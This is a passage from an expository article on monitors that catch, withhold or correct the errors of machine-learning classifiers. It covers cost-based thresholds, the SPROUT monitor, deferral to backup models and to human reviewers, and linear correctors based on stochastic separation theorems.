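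The threshold usually lies above the target error rate. An operator who wants at most 2% of issued labels to be wrong can still issue some that have a 5% chance of being wrong, because safer predictions bring the average down.

### Two classes: keep, withhold or flip

With two classes, there is only one other label, and it is right whenever the first is wrong. Flipping therefore has an expected cost of $(1-e)c_w$. Dividing all the costs by $c_w$ leaves three numbers to compare: $e$ for keeping the label, $t$ for withholding it and $1-e$ for flipping it. The system should choose the smallest. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) derives the optimal rule from the same comparison. When $t$ is below one half, it gives three zones:

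- Keep the label if $e<t$.
- Withhold it if $t\le e\le 1-t$.
- Flip it if $e>1-t$.

If withholding a label does a fifth as much harm as an error, the system keeps labels with an error probability below 20%, flips those above 80% and withholds the rest. If withholding does at least half as much harm as an error, its expected harm is never lower than that of the better of the two labels, so the system should keep labels with an error probability below one half and flip those above it. Sandoval and Topcu's chatbot monitor uses this one-half threshold, which is correct if both kinds of error are equally harmful and withholding isn't worthwhile.

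Flipping a two-way classifier's prediction is justified only when the prediction is more likely wrong than right. A monitor that reads only the softmax score would never flip a prediction under this rule, because the classifier already chooses the class with the higher probability, and so the chance of error according to its scores is at most one half. To justify a flip, the monitor needs other evidence that the scores are misleading, such as a pattern in the hidden layers or a record of past mistakes.

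The monitor doesn't need an exact probability for every input, because accuracy matters most near the thresholds. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that if $t=0.2$, it makes no difference whether a class has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8.

### When one kind of error is worse

Often the two mistakes have different costs. Let $k$ be the cost of leaving a wrong label in place and $h$ the cost of a harmful override. If withholding isn't an option, the system should flip the label when $e\,k>(1-e)h$, which means

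$$e>\frac{h}{h+k}.$$

If a chatbot's safety classifier does ten times as much harm by letting an unsafe reply through as by blocking a safe one, the monitor should flip a "safe" verdict when the probability that the verdict is wrong exceeds $1/11$, or about 9%. It should flip an "unsafe" verdict only when that probability exceeds $10/11$, or about 91%. Most of the "safe" verdicts just above the 9% threshold are correct, so flipping them lowers accuracy but reduces the expected harm.

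Elkan (2001) makes the same point about credit cards in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. A bank can rationally refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank \$20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it \$20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a \$1,000 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a \$50 payment only if it exceeds about 23%. A corrector for such a classifier would need a threshold that depends on the size of the payment.

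If the system can also withhold, at a loss of $c_a$, each label has two thresholds, and the system withholds when $e$ lies between $c_a/k$ and $1-c_a/h$. If withholding a chatbot reply is half as harmful as blocking a safe one, the system should withhold "safe" verdicts with error probabilities between 5% and 50%, and "unsafe" verdicts with error probabilities between 50% and 95%. This range exists only if $c_a/k+c_a/h$ is less than one. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives a similar condition, that the two rejection thresholds must sum to no more than one.

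*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies this reasoning to a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear and safe one. Asking has a penalty of 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, and $p$ is the probability that it is clear, the expected penalties are $20(1-p)$ for acting, $p+2(1-p)$ for asking and $4p$ for refusing. The robot should therefore act if $p$ is above $18/19$ (about 95%), refuse if it is below 40%, and ask if it is in between. Derner describes the penalties as preferences, not estimates, and tests how the results change under ten other sets.

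An operator who would rather not assign such costs can limit each kind of error separately. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, set these limits and then minimise how often the classifier abstains. For example, one limit could apply to the share of high-risk patients it misses and another to the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. A classifier that had to label every patient might be unable to meet both limits.

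### Many classes: which label instead?

If a flagged label is wrong with probability $e$, replacing it raises expected accuracy only if the new label is right with probability greater than $1-e$. With more than two classes, a high $e$ alone does not guarantee this.

Suppose the classifier answers "car", and the monitor estimates probabilities of 40% for car, 25% for truck, 20% for bus and 15% for van. The label is more likely wrong than right, but changing it to "truck" would reduce the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 25%. A replacement can raise accuracy only if one alternative is more likely than the original label, which requires the probability of error $e$ to be above one half.

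If the system can also withhold its output and all errors are equally bad, Chow's rule still applies. The system issues the most probable label if its probability exceeds $1-t$, and otherwise withholds. At $t=0.2$ it would withhold in the example above, since no label has a probability close to 80%. A monitor that estimates only $e$ can support withholding, but to replace labels it also needs probabilities for the alternatives.

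### When the probabilities are wrong

All these rules assume that $e$ is *calibrated*, meaning that about 20% of predictions with an estimated error probability of 20% are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

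Gandouz, Holzmann and Heider (2021), in *Machine learning with asymmetric abstention for biomedical decision-making*, also move the withholding zone away from the centre. They search for the position and width with the best combination of classification quality and coverage, and argue that uneven zones suit medical data because one class is often much rarer. Rarity alone wouldn't shift the zone under Chow's rule if the probabilities were accurate and both kinds of error were equally serious. But a model trained on few examples of a class may estimate its probability badly, and that is a good reason to fit the thresholds to data.

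A different problem is that coarse estimates can keep a robot from acting on clear instructions. One version of Derner's system samples ten answers from a language model and estimates probability only from their vote. The answers often agree, so many instructions get exactly the same probability. If that probability is slightly below the threshold for acting, the robot never acts on any of them. In two of six model configurations, this version never carried out a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem in all the test sets.

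### The same monitor on a better classifier

The table shows the effect of a hypothetical monitor that catches 60% of a classifier's errors and wrongly flags 2% of its correct predictions. It covers 10,000 inputs for each of two classifiers, one 92% accurate and the other 99% accurate. The last row applies only to binary classifiers.

| | 92% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors before monitoring | 800 | 100 |
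| Errors flagged | 480 | 60 |
| Correct predictions flagged | 184 | 198 |
| Flag precision | 72% | 23% |
| Labels issued if withholding | 9,336 | 9,742 |
| Errors left if withholding | 320 | 40 |
| Errors left if flipping | 504 | 238 |

For the 92% classifier, withholding every flagged prediction reduces the error rate among issued labels from 8% to 3.4%. Flipping them all corrects 480 labels and spoils 184, a net gain of 296. If withholding a label is a fifth as bad as issuing a wrong one ($t = 0.2$), withholding is as bad overall as about 453 errors, while flipping leaves 504. Flipping is better only when $t$ is above about 0.28.

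With many classes, a corrector can replace one wrong label with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged, but replacing a correct label always adds an error. To keep the 92% classifier's accuracy from falling, the corrector must find the right label for at least 184 of the 480 flagged errors, or 38%.

For the 99% classifier, flipping every flagged label corrects 60 errors but introduces 198 new ones, a net increase of 138 that more than doubles the total. With many classes, a corrector that replaced every flagged label would still do net harm, even if it found the right label for all 60 flagged errors. Withholding flagged labels lowers the error rate among issued labels from 1% to 0.4%, but it also withholds more than three correct labels for each error it stops. That is worthwhile only if a withheld label does less than about 23% as much harm as a wrong one.

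In general, let $b$ be the classifier's error rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Flipping every flagged label raises accuracy only if $bd>(1-b)f$, or equivalently

$$b>\frac{f}{d+f}.$$

This monitor's break-even error rate is $0.02/0.62$, or about 3.2%. If a vendor improved the classifier from 92% to 99% accuracy and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the corrector would start to do more harm than good.

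An operator can adjust for such a change without retraining the monitor. Elkan derived a formula for updating a probability when the base rate changes from $b$ to $b'$. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{e'}{1-e'}=\frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

When the classifier's error rate falls from 8% to 1%, an estimated error probability of 72% becomes 23%, in line with the change in flag precision. The operator should then flip a label only if the old estimate exceeds about 90%. The formula assumes that the remaining errors get similar monitor scores to the old ones, which may not hold if the new version no longer makes the errors that were easiest to detect.

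The same adjustment matters for monitors trained on artificially common errors, such as ESupNNet, whose training examples were half errors. If only 1% of predictions were wrong after deployment, a prediction scored exactly at the monitor's flagging threshold of one half would have a 1% chance of being wrong.

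## What is gained and lost when doubtful outputs are withheld?

Khokhar and colleagues call a classifier *fail-controlled* when a monitor withholds its doubtful labels and the surrounding system is designed to handle their absence. The classifier's output can then be correct, wrong or missing. The rest of the system can't tell a wrong label from a correct one, but software can detect a missing label immediately and respond to it. However, the monitor also withholds some correct labels, and every withheld case still needs either an answer from another source or a safe way to proceed without one.

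### Errors prevented and correct answers lost

SPROUT is a monitor of this kind, which Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) describe in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*. One of their tests used a decision tree that sorts network traffic from the UNSW-NB15 dataset into normal activity and several kinds of attack. Scaled to 1,000 inputs, their published rates give these counts:

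| | Issued | Withheld | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Label correct | 802 | 50 | 852 |
| Label wrong | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Total | 876 | 124 | 1,000 |

SPROUT halved the errors by withholding doubtful labels, but 40% of the withheld labels were correct, so accuracy over all inputs fell from 85.2% to 80.2%. Accuracy among the labels the system still issued rose to 91.6%.

The relevant figure depends on what happens to the 124 withheld cases. If a reviewer labelled them all correctly, final accuracy would be 92.6%. If nobody reviewed them, the system would lose 50 correct labels to prevent 74 errors. That is worthwhile only if a missing label does less than about 60% as much harm as a wrong one.

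### How SPROUT works

SPROUT treats the classifier as a black box. It needs the input, the classifier's probability for each category, and the ability to run the classifier on further inputs. For each prediction it computes nine kinds of uncertainty measure, which draw on different evidence:

- **The classifier's output.** One measure uses the highest probability. Another uses the entropy of all the probabilities, which is greatest when they are equal.
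- **The input.** One measure counts how many of the input's values fall outside their usual range. Another comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input.
- **Nearby examples.** SPROUT finds the 19 training examples closest to the input, runs the classifier on each, and records how many get the same label as the input.
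- **Other classifiers.** The remaining four measures come from separate classifiers trained for the same task. One is the uncertainty of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that treats the input's values as independent of one another. In the simplest comparison, the score is positive if a second classifier agrees with the original label and negative if it disagrees, and its size reflects the second classifier's confidence. Other measures average this over a group of classifiers, or over many decision trees that each learned from part of the training data.

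A second-level classifier, the *adjudicator*, uses all these measures to decide whether to release the label. In the 2023 study it was a random forest of 30 decision trees, which vote on the outcome. Zoppi and colleagues ran eight classifiers on 33 datasets, mostly tables of network, biometric and hardware data, and recorded the measures and whether each label was right. They trained the adjudicator on more than 13 million of these records from 29 datasets and tested it on 1.8 million from the other four.

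The adjudicator's only inputs are uncertainty measures, so an operator can reuse it on a new task without first collecting errors from that task's classifier. Most of the measures still need training data from the new task.

The comparisons with other classifiers accounted for about 87% of the adjudicator's measured reliance on its inputs, and the highest probability for under 3%. SPROUT's best result was on the SDN20 network data, where logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, mislabelled 22.63% of it. SPROUT withheld 22.64% of the labels and left no errors, so almost every label it withheld was wrong. Because the adjudicator relied mainly on comparisons, this suggests the other classifiers were nearly always right on this dataset. If so, an operator free to use their labels could have replaced the withheld labels with correct ones.

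### Results from other monitors and datasets

In their 2025 comparison, Khokhar and colleagues tested simpler monitors. One is an input check, a separate classifier that flags inputs unlike the training data. Another withholds any label with a probability below 80%. They removed some types of attack or fault from the training data so that these types appeared only in the test. The table shows some of these results beside the two from SPROUT. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

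| Classifier and data | Monitor | Errors before (% of inputs) | Errors left (% of inputs) | Withheld (% of inputs) | Withheld labels that were wrong | Errors among issued labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, SDN20 | SPROUT | 22.6 | 0 | 22.6 | Almost all | 0% |
| Decision tree, UNSW-NB15 | SPROUT | 14.8 | 7.4 | 12.4 | 60% | 8.4% |
| Random forest, MetroPT | Input check | 12.6 | Under 0.1 | 12.6 | 99.6% | Under 0.1% |
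| Random forest, CICIDS18 | Input check and 80% threshold | 12.3 | 2.5 | 22.3 | 44% | 3.2% |
| Logistic regression, CICIDS18 | 80% threshold | 24.5 | 1.7 | 62.1 | 37% | 4.5% |
| Naive Bayes, CICIDS18 | Input check | 26.9 | 25.3 | 22.2 | 7% | 32.5% |

The naive Bayes result looks different depending on whether errors are counted as a share of all inputs or of the labels issued. Errors fell slightly as a share of all inputs, as they would if a monitor withheld labels at random. But the input check withheld mostly correct labels, and the remaining labels were less accurate than before. Withholding improves the accuracy of issued labels only when flag precision is higher than the classifier's original error rate.

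The near-perfect result on MetroPT, a dataset of metro train sensor readings, comes mainly from detecting unfamiliar inputs. A type of oil leak missing from the training data made up about 12% of the test set, close to the classifier's total error rate, and the input check caught all of these cases.

The same approach was less precise on CICIDS18, a collection of network traffic. Unfamiliar attacks made up about 20% of the test set, and the input check caught 83% of them. Withheld errors of every kind came to only 9.8% of inputs, so at least 6% of inputs were unfamiliar attacks that were withheld even though the random forest had labelled them correctly. The forest only had to separate attacks from normal traffic, and it can do that for a new attack that resembles known ones.

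A fixed probability threshold doesn't transfer between classifiers. The 80% threshold withheld 62% of logistic regression's labels on CICIDS18 but none of the decision tree's, because the tree gave every prediction a probability of 100%. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues also set each classifier's threshold from validation data in an earlier version of the study, *Fail-Controlled Classifiers: Do they Know when they don't Know?* (2024), aiming to withhold about 15% of labels. For logistic regression, this threshold withheld 11% of labels on the test data and reduced errors only from 24.5% to 18.8% of inputs.

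Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) extended SPROUT to image classifiers in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*. On food photographs, SPROUT cut the errors of AlexNet, an older image network, from 16.7% to 3.3% of inputs. It caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10 but few on photographs of flowers or facial expressions. For classifiers built without labelled examples, it at least halved the errors, though many remained on data from an industrial control system.

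Running SPROUT made classification four to five times slower, largely because of the extra classifiers it uses. The researchers compared each classifier with and without SPROUT, but they didn't compare SPROUT with simply withholding outputs whose highest class probability fell below a well-chosen threshold. It therefore isn't clear how much of the benefit requires the extra computation.

### Passing withheld cases to another model

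A backup model helps only if it can answer cases that the first model can't, and the 2025 comparison suggests that it often can't. Averaged over three image datasets, an 80% threshold withheld 33% of the labels produced by a network called DenseNet. Under the same threshold, the backup network, Inception, could answer only about 30% of those cases.

The two networks also shared many of their confident mistakes. DenseNet issued wrong labels for 5.1% of inputs and Inception for 6.5%, and both were wrong on about 4%. Independent errors would have overlapped on only about 0.3%. No backup can correct these errors anyway, because the system never consults the second model once the first has issued a label.

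A chain of backup classifiers never withholds an output if its last model always outputs a label. Khokhar and colleagues tried this design by adding an ordinary decision tree to a chain of four monitored classifiers. Without the tree, the chain withheld between 48% and 98% of unfamiliar inputs, depending on the dataset. With it, the chain withheld none, because the tree labeled every unfamiliar input that the earlier models had withheld.

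With two classes, a withheld label can itself be useful evidence. A further classifier, trained on the outputs of several monitored ones, learned that a withheld label often meant an anomaly. On MetroPT, it reached almost perfect accuracy by labelling such cases as faults. This doesn't carry over to tasks with many classes, where a withheld label doesn't indicate which other label is right. The approach also did poorly on images.

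### Passing withheld cases to a person

Researchers often estimate a human-AI team's accuracy by combining the labels the classifier issues with decisions people made on their own. This assumes that people decide the same way after a classifier has declined to answer as they do without one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a preregistered study of 259 clinicians in nine US states.

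Each clinician read nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for up to three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of an AI model's predictions, while 134 saw a version that withheld doubtful ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose what to withhold. They hid every wrong prediction and enough correct ones that about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct.

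For conditions where the model's prediction might be withheld, clinicians working without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time. When they saw the model's wrong predictions, this fell to 50%, a sign of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Withholding the predictions recovered only part of the loss. It also made clinicians significantly more likely to leave a condition untreated than when they worked without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before.

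This happened even though the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a patient whose prediction was withheld might or might not have the condition. Perhaps some still took a withheld prediction as weak evidence that the patient didn't have it. The researchers note that, for acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. Real monitors would miss some wrong predictions, so the study's results are probably close to the best that withholding can achieve.

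How a system tells users it is withholding a prediction also matters. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, using wildlife conservation data, that people judged significantly better when they were told the system had deferred but were not shown its prediction. That system showed or hid its whole answer, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw predictions for some conditions and not others, which may have made the gaps look meaningful. An operator should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy with the message and display they will use in practice.

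Reviewers also have limited time. If a hospital classifier processed 1,000 scans a day and its monitor withheld 22% of the labels, the share withheld on CICIDS18, the hospital would need five radiologists reading up to 50 scans each. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) gives 50 as a typical daily workload and cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day.

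They argue that systems should send a reviewer fewer cases as the reviewer tires. In one of their examples, the reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% after a short warm-up, and then declines towards 70%. Suppose a review costs \$5 and a wrong label costs \$50, as in the earlier example. By the rule given there, the system should send cases with an error probability above 10% when the reviewer's accuracy peaks, but only those above 40% when it has fallen to 70%. Keeping the threshold at 10% would send a tired reviewer many cases that the classifier is more likely than the reviewer to get right.

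Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, counts the cases the reviewer has handled. It learns by trial and error which cases to pass on, within a limit on the total share the reviewer receives. On four datasets it was more accurate than methods that assume constant human accuracy. But the reviewers were simulated. They followed the same kind of fatigue curve that FALCON trained on and never recovered during a session. The results show what an operator could gain if real fatigue followed such curves.

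*Alarm fatigue* has a different cause. People who receive many false alarms begin to ignore all alarms, even when they aren't tired. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues measured this. About 89% of the predictions withheld from the clinicians were wrong, so they had good reason to take each message seriously. On CICIDS18, only 44% of the random forest's withheld predictions were wrong. Reviewers who kept finding that the withheld label was right might start to approve cases without much thought.

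### When a missing label is safe

A bank can usually withhold an automated loan decision safely, because no money moves while the application waits for an employee to read it. The delay still harms applicants if the bank withholds decisions faster than employees can review them.

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, so its obstacle detector can't queue doubtful outputs for later review. If the driving software treats a missing output as an empty road, withholding has the same effect as missing the obstacle. Khokhar and colleagues expect a withheld output from a pedestrian detector to trigger emergency braking. This is safer only if the braking is rare. If one missing output were enough to trigger it, a detector that processed ten images a second and withheld 1% of its outputs would make the car brake about every ten seconds. Waiting for several missing outputs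 in a row would prevent most of this braking, but it would leave the car less distance to stop.

Network security falls between these cases. An analyst can examine a suspicious connection later, but in the meantime the firewall must either allow it, as if it were labelled normal, or block it, as if it were labelled an attack. When a system can't wait and has only two possible actions, its default action has the same immediate effect as a label, so engineers should choose it by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake.

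## Can a corrector be built from a handful of known errors?

A handful of errors, or even one, is enough to build a corrector that removes those errors. Catching new errors is harder. Success depends on whether they resemble the known ones, and any guarantee requires dozens or hundreds of examples.

Many of the monitors described so far learn from thousands of labelled predictions. Gorban, Tyukin and their colleagues instead consider an operator who finds a particular mistake in a working system and wants to stop it recurring without disturbing anything else. Their correctors apply a linear test to the frozen classifier's feature vector. The test multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and flags the prediction if the sum reaches a threshold. Geometrically, the threshold defines a flat boundary, or *hyperplane*, with the flagged predictions on one side.

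### Why a single point is easy to cut off

A straight line can separate one dot on a sheet of paper from a group of others only if that dot lies on the group's outer edge. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every point lies on the outer edge. *Stochastic separation theorems* give the probability that a hyperplane can separate a random point from the rest.

In 2016 Gorban and colleagues proved a simple version. Suppose $M$ points, and one further point $x$, fall independently and uniformly at random in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the probability that a hyperplane separates $x$ from all the others is at least

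$$\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\bigr)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^n\right)^M,\qquad \rho=\sqrt{1-(1-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Suppose there are 50 dimensions and $\varepsilon=1/5$, which makes $\rho=3/5$. A ball of radius 0.8 contains only $0.8^{50}$ of the unit ball's volume, or about 14 millionths, so $x$ almost certainly lies outside it. A hyperplane 0.8 from the centre, perpendicular to the line from the centre to $x$, then cuts off a cap that contains $x$. The cap's volume is at most half that of a ball of radius 0.6, so each other point has a chance of at most $0.6^{50}/2$, or about four in a trillion, of landing in it. With a billion other points, the chance that any of them lands there is at most about 0.4%, so the hyperplane separates $x$ from all of them with a probability of at least about 0.996.

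With $\rho$ at 0.6, each extra dimension multiplies the number of points the hyperplane can exclude by about 1.7. The same researchers checked by simulation that the result doesn't depend on drawing the points from a ball. They generated 10,000 points from a normal distribution and tried to separate each one from the rest with a hyperplane of this kind. This typically worked for 0.1% of the points in two dimensions, 16% in ten, 77% in twenty and 98% in thirty.

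### Calculating the weights

The simplest corrector uses the known error's own feature vector as the weights, after subtracting the average vector. This works well if the features vary equally in every direction, which they rarely do. *Fisher's linear discriminant*, a classical statistical method, adjusts for the difference. Let $y$ be the feature vector of the known error, and let $\bar{x}$ and $C$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the other feature vectors. The weights are

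$$w=C^{-1}(y-\bar{x}),$$

and the corrector flags any prediction whose feature vector $x$ satisfies $w\cdot x\ge w\cdot y$.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, and the known error differs from the average by 10 on the first and 5 on the second. The simple weights are 10 and 5, and the threshold is $10^2+5^2=125$. A correct prediction that is 25 above average on the first feature (2.5 standard deviations) and average on the second scores 250, so the corrector wrongly flags it. Fisher's weights are $10/100=0.1$ and $5/1=5$, with a threshold of 26. With these weights, the same prediction scores 2.5 and passes.

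To remove several errors with one hyperplane, the formula becomes

$$w=(C_{+}+C_{-})^{-1}(\bar{x}_{-}-\bar{x}_{+}),$$

where the plus signs refer to correct predictions and the minus signs to errors. The threshold is the lowest score of any known error, so the corrector flags them all.

Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, set out the whole procedure for larger numbers of errors:

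1. Collect feature vectors from correct and incorrect predictions, and subtract the overall average.
2. Keep the *principal components*, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and drop those with almost no variation, because they make the covariance matrix impossible to invert reliably.
3. Rescale the remaining directions to have equal variance, a step called whitening.
4. Group similar errors into clusters.
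5. Calculate Fisher weights and a threshold for each cluster, and discard any hyperplane that passes too close to the centre of the data.
6. In use, act on a prediction if any cluster's test flags it.

A corrector is fast to build because its weights are calculated directly. In 2021 Gorban and colleagues built a ten-cluster corrector for a related task in 1.32 seconds on a laptop. Training the classifier on the same laptop had taken about ten hours.

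### Removing false pedestrians

The 2016 experiments used VGG-11, an image network that Gorban and colleagues had trained on 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 pictures without one. The network processes each video frame one window at a time. When the network detects a pedestrian, the corrector reads 4,096 numbers from a layer near the output, and the system deletes the detection if the linear test flags it. The corrector can't recover a missed pedestrian because it never checks windows where the network detected no pedestrian.

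The researchers first corrected one false detection at a time. The simple corrector removed each of 25 randomly chosen errors, but it also rejected an average of 2.1% of the 114,000 pictures of real pedestrians, or about 2,400. Fisher's discriminant, using only the first 50 principal components, removed each error without rejecting any real pedestrians.

They then tried to remove 25 errors with a single linear discriminant. Fifty components were not enough to separate the errors cleanly, but with more than 87, the discriminant removed all 25 and kept all 114,000 true detections.

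The network was trained on the 114,000 pictures, and the researchers also used them to calculate the corrector's weights. The experiment therefore shows that Fisher's formula can separate two known sets, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for new pictures. The source of the 25 errors is also unclear. Gorban and colleagues say they took the errors from the training set, but they also report that the network made no mistakes there.

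Street videos provided a harder test. For each video the researchers trained a new corrector, this time also trying a support vector machine, a method that searches step by step for a hyperplane with a wide margin on both sides. These are its results on two of the videos:

| Video | True detections before | True detections after | False detections before | False detections after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
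| INRIA (288 frames) | 490 | 489 | 31 | 0 |
| ETH Linthescher (1,208 frames) | 4,288 | 4,170 | 9 | 0 |

On the INRIA video, the corrector removed 31 errors but also deleted one correct detection of a pedestrian. On the ETH video, it deleted 118 true detections and only 9 false ones, or about 13 true detections for each false one. Its false-alarm rate there was only 2.8%, but just 0.2% of the network's detections were wrong. By the break-even formula given earlier, a corrector with this false-alarm rate improves accuracy only if more than about 2.7% of detections are wrong, even if it catches every error.

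The third video, from Nottingham, contained 2,896 true and 189 false detections. The support vector machine removed 13 false detections without losing any true ones. Fisher's discriminant began to lose true detections sooner as the researchers added errors, but it also removed many more false detections than they had used to build it, which is evidence of some ability to generalise. Successive frames of a video look much alike, though, so one signpost could produce many nearly identical false detections. Gorban and colleagues don't report how many of the extra removals were such repeats.

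### How many dimensions do real features have?

The theorem's guarantee depends on the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, which can be far smaller than the length of the feature vector. For the pedestrian features, two standard tests of how many principal components to keep gave 13 and 45 out of 4,096.

Real feature vectors also don't fill a ball evenly. In their 2018 paper on linear discriminants, Gorban and colleagues extended the theorems to many other distributions, including normal ones, and to points that don't all come from the same distribution. The main remaining condition is that no extremely small region contains a large share of the probability. Networks can violate this condition by placing similar inputs close together.

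The same researchers tested separability on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people. A face-recognition network turned each photograph into 128 numbers, which the researchers reduced to 57 principal components and whitened. For each photograph, they placed a hyperplane at a fraction $\alpha$ of that photograph's distance from the centre. At $\alpha=0.8$, 31% of the photographs shared their side of the hyperplane with at least one other. At $\alpha=0.99$, only 10 photographs did. When the researchers also scaled the vectors to equal length, the data were about as separable as points spread evenly over a sphere in 14 to 16 dimensions.

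The same paper also shows that a random point in an $n$-dimensional ball has at least a 99% chance of being separable at $\alpha=0.8$ from any set of fewer than $0.01\times1.6^n$ points. That allows about 4 billion points in 57 dimensions but only 18 in 16 dimensions. The guarantee is conservative, since 69% of the photographs were separable from all 13,232 others. But an engineer who used the nominal dimension of 57 would greatly overestimate how many points it covers.

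Almost all the overlap was between photographs of the same person. When each photograph was compared only with those of other people, just 55 failed the test at $\alpha=0.8$. A hyperplane placed this far in can therefore also flag similar photographs of the same face, which helps if the classifier misreads all of them but does harm if it misreads only one.

### Known errors and new ones

A corrector catches a new error only if that error falls on the same side of the hyperplane as a known one. In the 50-dimensional ball, a new error from the same uniform distribution would have about a four-in-a-trillion chance of doing so. The hyperplane from the separation theorem would almost certainly exclude the next error, just as it excludes a billion correct predictions. A linear corrector can generalise only when errors lie near one another, which the uniform distribution rules out.

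The sign-language experiment in Tyukin and colleagues' 2018 study shows how a corrector can be limited when a network's errors have little in common. Their network recognised the ten digits of American Sign Language and labelled 82.4% of 10,000 new images correctly. They built correctors from 1,408 of its 1,760 errors and 6,592 of its correct predictions, and kept the rest for testing. After they reduced the feature vectors to 174 components, the vectors for most errors were nearly at right angles to one another, apart from a few modest groups, so knowing about one error was little help in finding the next.

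The researchers varied the number of clusters from 76 to 298. Adding clusters kept improving the results on the images used to build the correctors, but the improvement levelled off on the held-back images. The researchers interpret this as a sign of overfitting and suggest that the lack of similarity among errors may also have contributed.

In 2021, Gorban and colleagues tested how well a corrector built from a network's training errors could detect its errors on new images. The network, which labelled nine categories of CIFAR-10 images, was 84% accurate on its 45,000 training images and 73% accurate on new ones. The corrector, which used ten clusters, detected about 70% of the network's errors on new images, with a false-alarm rate of about 30%.

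At those rates, about 46% of the flagged labels are wrong. Withholding the flagged labels would lower the error rate among issued labels from 27% to about 14%, and 59% of inputs would still get a label. Replacing all the flagged labels would do more harm than good, even if it corrected every flagged error, because it would spoil about 219 correct labels per 1,000 inputs and fix at most 189 wrong ones. The network's training accuracy implies that this corrector had about 7,200 errors to learn from, far more than a handful.

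More dimensions make points easier to separate, but a discriminant also needs enough examples to estimate the variation in every dimension. In a related experiment with 300 clusters and 300 dimensions, each discriminant was trained on only about 170 images on average, and performance collapsed.

A single corrector can also correct only a limited number of errors. Gorban and Tyukin found in *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) that one linear test could safely remove several errors, but that performance began to deteriorate as the number grew. An operator can add more correctors instead, but these may conflict, and the 2021 paper warns that each round of corrections can make the next less likely to succeed. It proposes eventually retraining the classifier on data labelled by the corrected system.

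Even with more flexible correctors, success still depends on which errors the operator wants to fix. In *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples*, Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025) trained face classifiers that each lacked one of seven emotions, then tried to restore the missing emotion with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The corrector for disgust learned from 208 disgusted faces and recovered 48% of the disgusted faces in the test set, while the corrector for anger learned from 216 angry faces and recovered only 20%. In their experiments, correction took fewer resources than full retraining but was generally less effective.

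### A corrector with a guarantee

Tyukin and colleagues took a different approach in 2024. Their corrector comes with guarantees that don't depend on high dimensions or on the shape of the data's distribution. It needs more known errors in return, and it needs them for every label the classifier can issue. For each label $j$, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the labelled examples to which the classifier gave label $j$, and divide them into $m_+$ correct predictions and $m_-$ errors.
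2. Choose a function $h_j$ that turns a feature vector into one score, with correct predictions tending to score higher.
3. Choose $\Delta_j$, the share of known errors to reject, and set the threshold at the lowest score that rejects at least this share.
4. In use, withhold label $j$ if the new input's score is at or below the threshold, and issue it otherwise.

If the classifier wrongly gives a new input the label $j$, the corrector will withhold it with a probability of at least

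$$\max_{\varepsilon}\;(\Delta_j-\varepsilon)\left(1-2e^{-2m_-\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

If the classifier gives the label correctly, the corrector will issue it with a probability of at least

$$1-\min_{\varepsilon}\;\left(q_j+\varepsilon+2e^{-2m_+\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $q_j$ is the share of the correct examples that fall at or below the threshold.

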